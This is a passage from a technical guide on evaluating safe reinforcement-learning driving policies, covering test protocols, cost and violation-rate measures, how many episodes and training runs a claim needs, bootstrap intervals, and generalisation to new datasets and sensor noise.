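**Warm-up and random steps.** Many methods begin with random actions to fill their store of experience. On Safety-Gymnasium, Eckel and colleagues used 50,000 random steps for the methods that reuse experience and none for the others. CAP used 5,000 on Car-Racing, equal to five of its 200 episodes. Li, Kooij and Spaan left the first 5,120 steps out of their SMARTS counts. These steps were split among 128 parallel simulations, so each simulation covered ten seconds of driving. If every simulated car crashed once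 in that time, the counts would miss 128 crashes, equal to a sixth of CAL's total count at the intersection.

A real car would also crash during the warm-up, so the total should include those crashes. A separate subtotal for the warm-up shows how many of them a better starting policy could prevent.

Violations caused by exploration noise, the deliberate variation in the agent's actions, belong in the training count because the car did crash, but they are weaker evidence about the policy itself. To separate the two, an evaluator can pause training at intervals, save the policy and run it from the same starting states with and without noise. If 3% of steps are unsafe with noise and 1% without, exploration accounts for about two thirds of the violations at that stage, and reducing it may help more than changing the penalty. Violations in these test runs belong in a separate count, unless the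 runs use a real vehicle, where crashes also do damage.

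## Testing the trained policy

A test measures how often the car violates the constraint when one finished policy drives it. The result depends on which episodes the test contains and how many.

### A protocol in five steps

1. Freeze the policy. Save the network's weights and switch off everything that still adapts, including the running averages that many programs use to rescale observations. Otherwise the last test episode measures a different policy from the first. Decide in advance which saved version to test, such as the last one from each run, because picking the version with the fewest test crashes makes the result look too good. Also check that each file contains a trained network. Tetteh and Fleming discovered that one of their FormulaOne runs had saved only its untrained starting policy. The method's mean cost was 117.1 with that run in the average and 21.6 without it.

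2. Choose random or deterministic actions. During training, many policies vary their actions at random around an average, while in a deterministic test the car always takes the average action. The test should use whichever version will drive the car, because the two can differ in cost and the training limit applied only to the random one. In FormulaOne, one PPO-Lagrangian setup had a mean cost of 55.8 at the end of training and 108.6 in a deterministic test, while another went from 20.9 to 10.7. The test layouts also differed from those in training, so the missing noise may not be the only cause. If nobody has decided which version to use, test both on the same scenarios.

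3. Fix the scenarios and the traffic. Every policy should face the same list of scenario seeds, so that a hard junction counts equally against all of them, and the list should contain no scenarios from training. A seed may not fix everything, though. MetaDrive can draw new traffic at each reset even when the road stays the same, and a simulator that runs several episodes in a row can carry information over from one to the next. Tetteh and Fleming therefore fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. When they repeated five episodes, the results were identical, which is a quick check that any evaluator can copy. Bullet-Safety-Gym ignores the requested seed, so there they ran 200 episodes per policy to reduce the effect of chance.

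4. Run enough episodes, and choose the number beforehand. An evaluator who stops as soon as the violation count looks good will underestimate the rate.

5. Publish the cost of every episode beside a measure of progress, such as the share of routes completed. The individual costs let readers calculate whichever measure they need, and the progress figure exposes a car that is safe because it hardly moves. Distance alone isn't enough, since a car driving in circles covers plenty of it. The return should also exclude any bonus that the designers added to help training. In one FormulaOne method, such a bonus supplied 63.6 of the 63.9 points of return in the training log.

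This protocol estimates how often a policy fails. Finding the states from which the policy fails requires a separate test, such as running it from a grid of starting states.

### Five measures and ten episodes

Write C₁ to C_N for the total costs of N test episodes and d for the cost limit. The mean episode cost is

$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$$

The violation rate is the share of episodes with a cost above d, and the catastrophe rate is the share with a cost above 4d. CVaR is the mean cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. The normalised cost, common in work on recorded driving data, is the mean cost divided by d.

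Suppose ten test episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 180, and the limit is 25.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 240 / 10 | 24 |
| Normalised cost | 24 / 25 | 0.96 |
| Violation rate | 2 of 10 episodes above 25 | 20% |
| Catastrophe rate | 1 of 10 episodes above 100 | 10% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | The single worst episode | 180 |
| CVaR, worst half | 240 / 5 | 48 |
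| Episodes with any cost | 5 of 10 | 50% |

This policy's mean cost meets the limit, but one episode in five exceeds it, and half contain at least one unsafe step. Most of the mean comes from a single episode that cost 180, without which the mean would be 6.7. If that episode had cost 900, the mean would have risen to 96, but the violation and catastrophe rates would have stayed the same. The two rates measure how many episodes were bad, while the mean and CVaR also reflect how bad they were.

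A CVaR figure means little unless the paper gives the size of the tail. Eckel and colleagues (2024) reported the mean of the worst half alongside the overall mean. In the example above, the mean of the worst half is 48, while the mean of the worst tenth is 180. A smaller tail also contains fewer episodes. The worst tenth of 20 test episodes is only two episodes, so another 20 could give a very different value.

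A normalised cost does not show what the limit was. A value of 0.9 means a cost of 9 when the limit is 10 and 36 when it is 40. Averaging over several limits can also hide a violation of one of them. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each method on MetaDrive at limits of 10, 20 and 40 and averages the three normalised costs. A policy with a mean cost of 17 at all three limits would score 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43. The average is 0.99, which counts as safe in the paper's results, although the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

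### How many episodes a claim needs

A test without violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of N clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^N, provided that the episodes are independent. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

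| Clean episodes | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

To conclude that the violation rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with one, or 628 with two. These totals apply only if the evaluator planned them in advance, because extending a failed test gives the policy extra chances to pass.

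A policy that meets the safety limit can also fail a short test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. A test of 2,000 episodes can allow up to 12 violations and still support a rate below 1%, and the same policy would pass it about 79% of the time.

Even a violation rate below 1% of episodes may be a modest achievement. If each episode lasts 100 seconds, a 1% rate means about one violation every 2.8 hours of driving.

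Many published tests use few episodes. For each task, Wang and Zhang tested the policies from three runs for 20 episodes each. If one of those policies had no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its per-episode violation rate would still be almost 14%. If all 60 episodes were independent and free of violations, the bound would be 4.9%. Wang and Zhang report only mean costs, divided by the limit of 10 and rounded to two decimals, so MoViL's normalised cost of 0.00 on two MetaDrive tasks doesn't guarantee that every episode was free of violations. If each unsafe step costs 1, one or two unsafe steps in a task's 60 episodes would also round to 0.00.

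Small tests are especially unreliable when most of the cost comes from a few bad episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, and the limit is 10. The true mean cost is 20, twice the limit. In a test of 20 episodes, the policy passes if it has no more than one bad episode, which happens 39% of the time. With 60 episodes, it passes if it has no more than three, which happens about 14% of the time.

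### Why ten runs of 50 episodes aren't 500 trials

The formulas above assume independent episodes from one policy. They suit a developer who has chosen a policy and wants to know how safe it is. A researcher comparing training methods needs to know how safe each method's policies usually are, which requires several training runs per method.

Test episodes from the same training run share a policy, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a researcher trains a method ten times and tests each policy on 50 episodes. Nine policies never violate the safety constraint and the tenth violates it in every episode, so 50 of the 500 episodes contain a violation. Treating the episodes as independent trials gives a violation rate of 10% with an interval of about 7% to 13%. That interval is too narrow because the researcher has tested only ten policies, one of which was bad. If each training run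 has a 10% chance of producing a bad policy, another ten runs would produce none 35% of the time, and the measured rate would then be zero.

Most cases are less extreme. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same run, and m the number of episodes per run. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is then roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

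With N = 500, m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 85 episodes. In the extreme example, where ρ = 1, it is 10.

Additional training runs often reduce the uncertainty in the estimated violation rate more than additional test episodes do. Suppose the average violation rate is 20%, and the rates of individual policies vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing the policies from ten training runs for 50 episodes each gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. Doubling the episodes per policy lowers it only to 3.4, while doubling the runs lowers it to 2.5. Both options need 1,000 test episodes, but the second also needs ten more training runs, which usually take much longer than the tests.

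To calculate an interval that respects this, the evaluator resamples whole runs, a procedure called a run-level bootstrap:

1. Calculate the violation rate of each run.
2. Draw ten runs at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and average their rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Take the values 2.5% from the bottom and 2.5% from the top as the ends of a 95% interval.

To compare two methods, the evaluator resamples each method's runs separately and records the difference between the averages. Tetteh and Fleming did this for the Reach task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, with six runs per method and 200 episodes per run. PPO-Lagrangian's catastrophe rate ranged from 11.0% to 16.0% across runs and averaged 13.2%. The rate for their own method, which adds a reward based on CLIP scores, ranged from 8.5% to 15.5% and averaged 12.7%. The interval for the difference ran from −3.1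 to +1.9 points, so the test gives no good reason to prefer either method.

Here, the spread among the PPO-Lagrangian runs was no larger than chance would produce with 200 episodes each, so pooling the episodes would have done little harm. That isn't always true. When Tetteh and Fleming retrained one MetaDrive method with the same settings and seeds, its catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 points. Readers can tell which case applies only if they see the rate for each run, not just a pooled total.

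The bootstrap becomes unreliable with very few runs. With three runs, the chance that a resample contains only the lowest run is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If runs are equally likely to fall above or below the method's true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The 95% interval then contains the true average in only about 75% of experiments.

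Another option is an exact permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences from every possible way of dividing the same runs into two groups. With three runs per method there are only 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 even if the two methods' results don't overlap at all. With five runs against three, the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. Adding test episodes cannot lower these minimums.

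### New roads and traffic

A policy that is safe on familiar roads may crash on unfamiliar ones. To measure the difference, the evaluator freezes the policy and changes one condition at a time, such as traffic density on the same maps.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, changed the whole dataset. They used recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Boston scenarios from NuPlan. They replayed the recordings in MetaDrive, where other vehicles could react to the car. They took 5,000 scenarios from each dataset for training and another 1,000 from each for testing.

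Five constrained methods were trained with and without a safety representation, using four seeds and 3.84 million steps each. The representation comes from an extra network that predicts how soon the next violation will occur, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction along with its usual observations. Each step in a collision or off the road has a cost of 2.

The researchers then tested each policy on both datasets without further training. The table gives results without and with the safety representation for PPO-Lagrangian and for P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty similar to EPO's. Success is the share of scenarios where the car reached its destination.

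| Trained on, tested on | PPO-Lagrangian cost | PPO-Lagrangian success | P3O cost | P3O success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Waymo | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% |
| NuPlan, NuPlan | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
| NuPlan, Waymo | 3.49 → 1.45 | 75% → 60% | 2.22 → 2.68 | 74% → 92% |
| Waymo, NuPlan | 2.85 → 1.61 | 65% → 49% | 3.23 → 1.79 | 75% → 56% |

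The effect of moving to a new dataset is clearest when policies trained on different datasets are tested on the same scenarios. On Waymo scenarios, PPO-Lagrangian without the representation had a cost of 2.03 after training on Waymo and 3.49 after training on NuPlan. With the representation, the costs were similar, at 1.54 and 1.45, but success was 90% after training on Waymo and only 60% after training on NuPlan, a difference that an evaluation based only on cost would miss.

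Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the representation for safety-critical uses because it lowered cost in all four tests. It also lowered success in three of them, to below half in the last. Across the five methods, the representation lowered cost in six of the ten tests on a new dataset, but also raised success in only two of those six. These results weakly support their claim that the representation improves generalisation.

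Policies transferred better from Waymo to NuPlan than the reverse. Averaged over all ten combinations of method and representation, the cost on Waymo scenarios was 1.7 after training on Waymo and 3.4 after training on NuPlan. The cost on NuPlan scenarios was 2.6 after training on NuPlan and 3.2 after training on Waymo. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of the Waymo scenarios, which had more vehicles (an average of 85, compared with 52), longer routes and more intersections. That is plausible, but the NuPlan scenarios had almost twice as many pedestrians, and one pair of datasets isn't enough to tell which difference matters. Training on random subsets of the Waymo scenarios with different amounts of variety would be a better test.

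The researchers' significance tests compare results on the same 1,000 scenarios with and without the representation. This removes differences in scenario difficulty, but the tests treat scenarios, rather than training runs, as the independent units. A small p-value therefore indicates that these particular policies differ, but the difference might not recur if they were retrained.

The published effect sizes also look too large. For PPO-Lagrangian's rise in success from 81% to 90%, the paper gives r = 0.85, where r is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and a net gain of about 90 successes, r can't exceed about 0.3, or about 0.6 if each result is an average over the four runs. The calculation may have counted only the scenarios whose outcome changed, in which case r would measure how consistently those changes favoured one version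 rather than how many scenarios improved.

### Sensor noise and delay

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random Gaussian noise to the lidar readings and ran the Waymo-trained policies on 500 scenarios at each noise level. The cost of CPO rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels. With the safety representation, the cost stayed below 3 at every level they tested.

The representation seems to keep the car's actions steady. On 100 observations, it reduced the variation in CPO's actions by 3.5 percentage points when the noise was 1% of the sensor range, and by 79.7 points when it was 10%. But steady actions aren't necessarily safe, since a policy that ignored its lidar would be perfectly steady. The cost and reward under noise are better evidence.

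The simulated lidar has a range of 50 metres, so if the scaling is linear, 1% noise is an error of about half a metre and 10% is 5 metres. Rain and fog cause other faults, such as missing readings or false obstacles that affect many beams at once. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only Gaussian noise and that more realistic faults still need testing.

Driving conditions can also change during the extra computation. The prediction network takes an average of 52 milliseconds per step, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers about a metre. A simulator that waits for the network before moving the traffic leaves out this delay. An evaluator can measure the delay's effect by keeping the simulated world moving until the action is ready, then comparing the violation rate with that of the same policy acting without delay.
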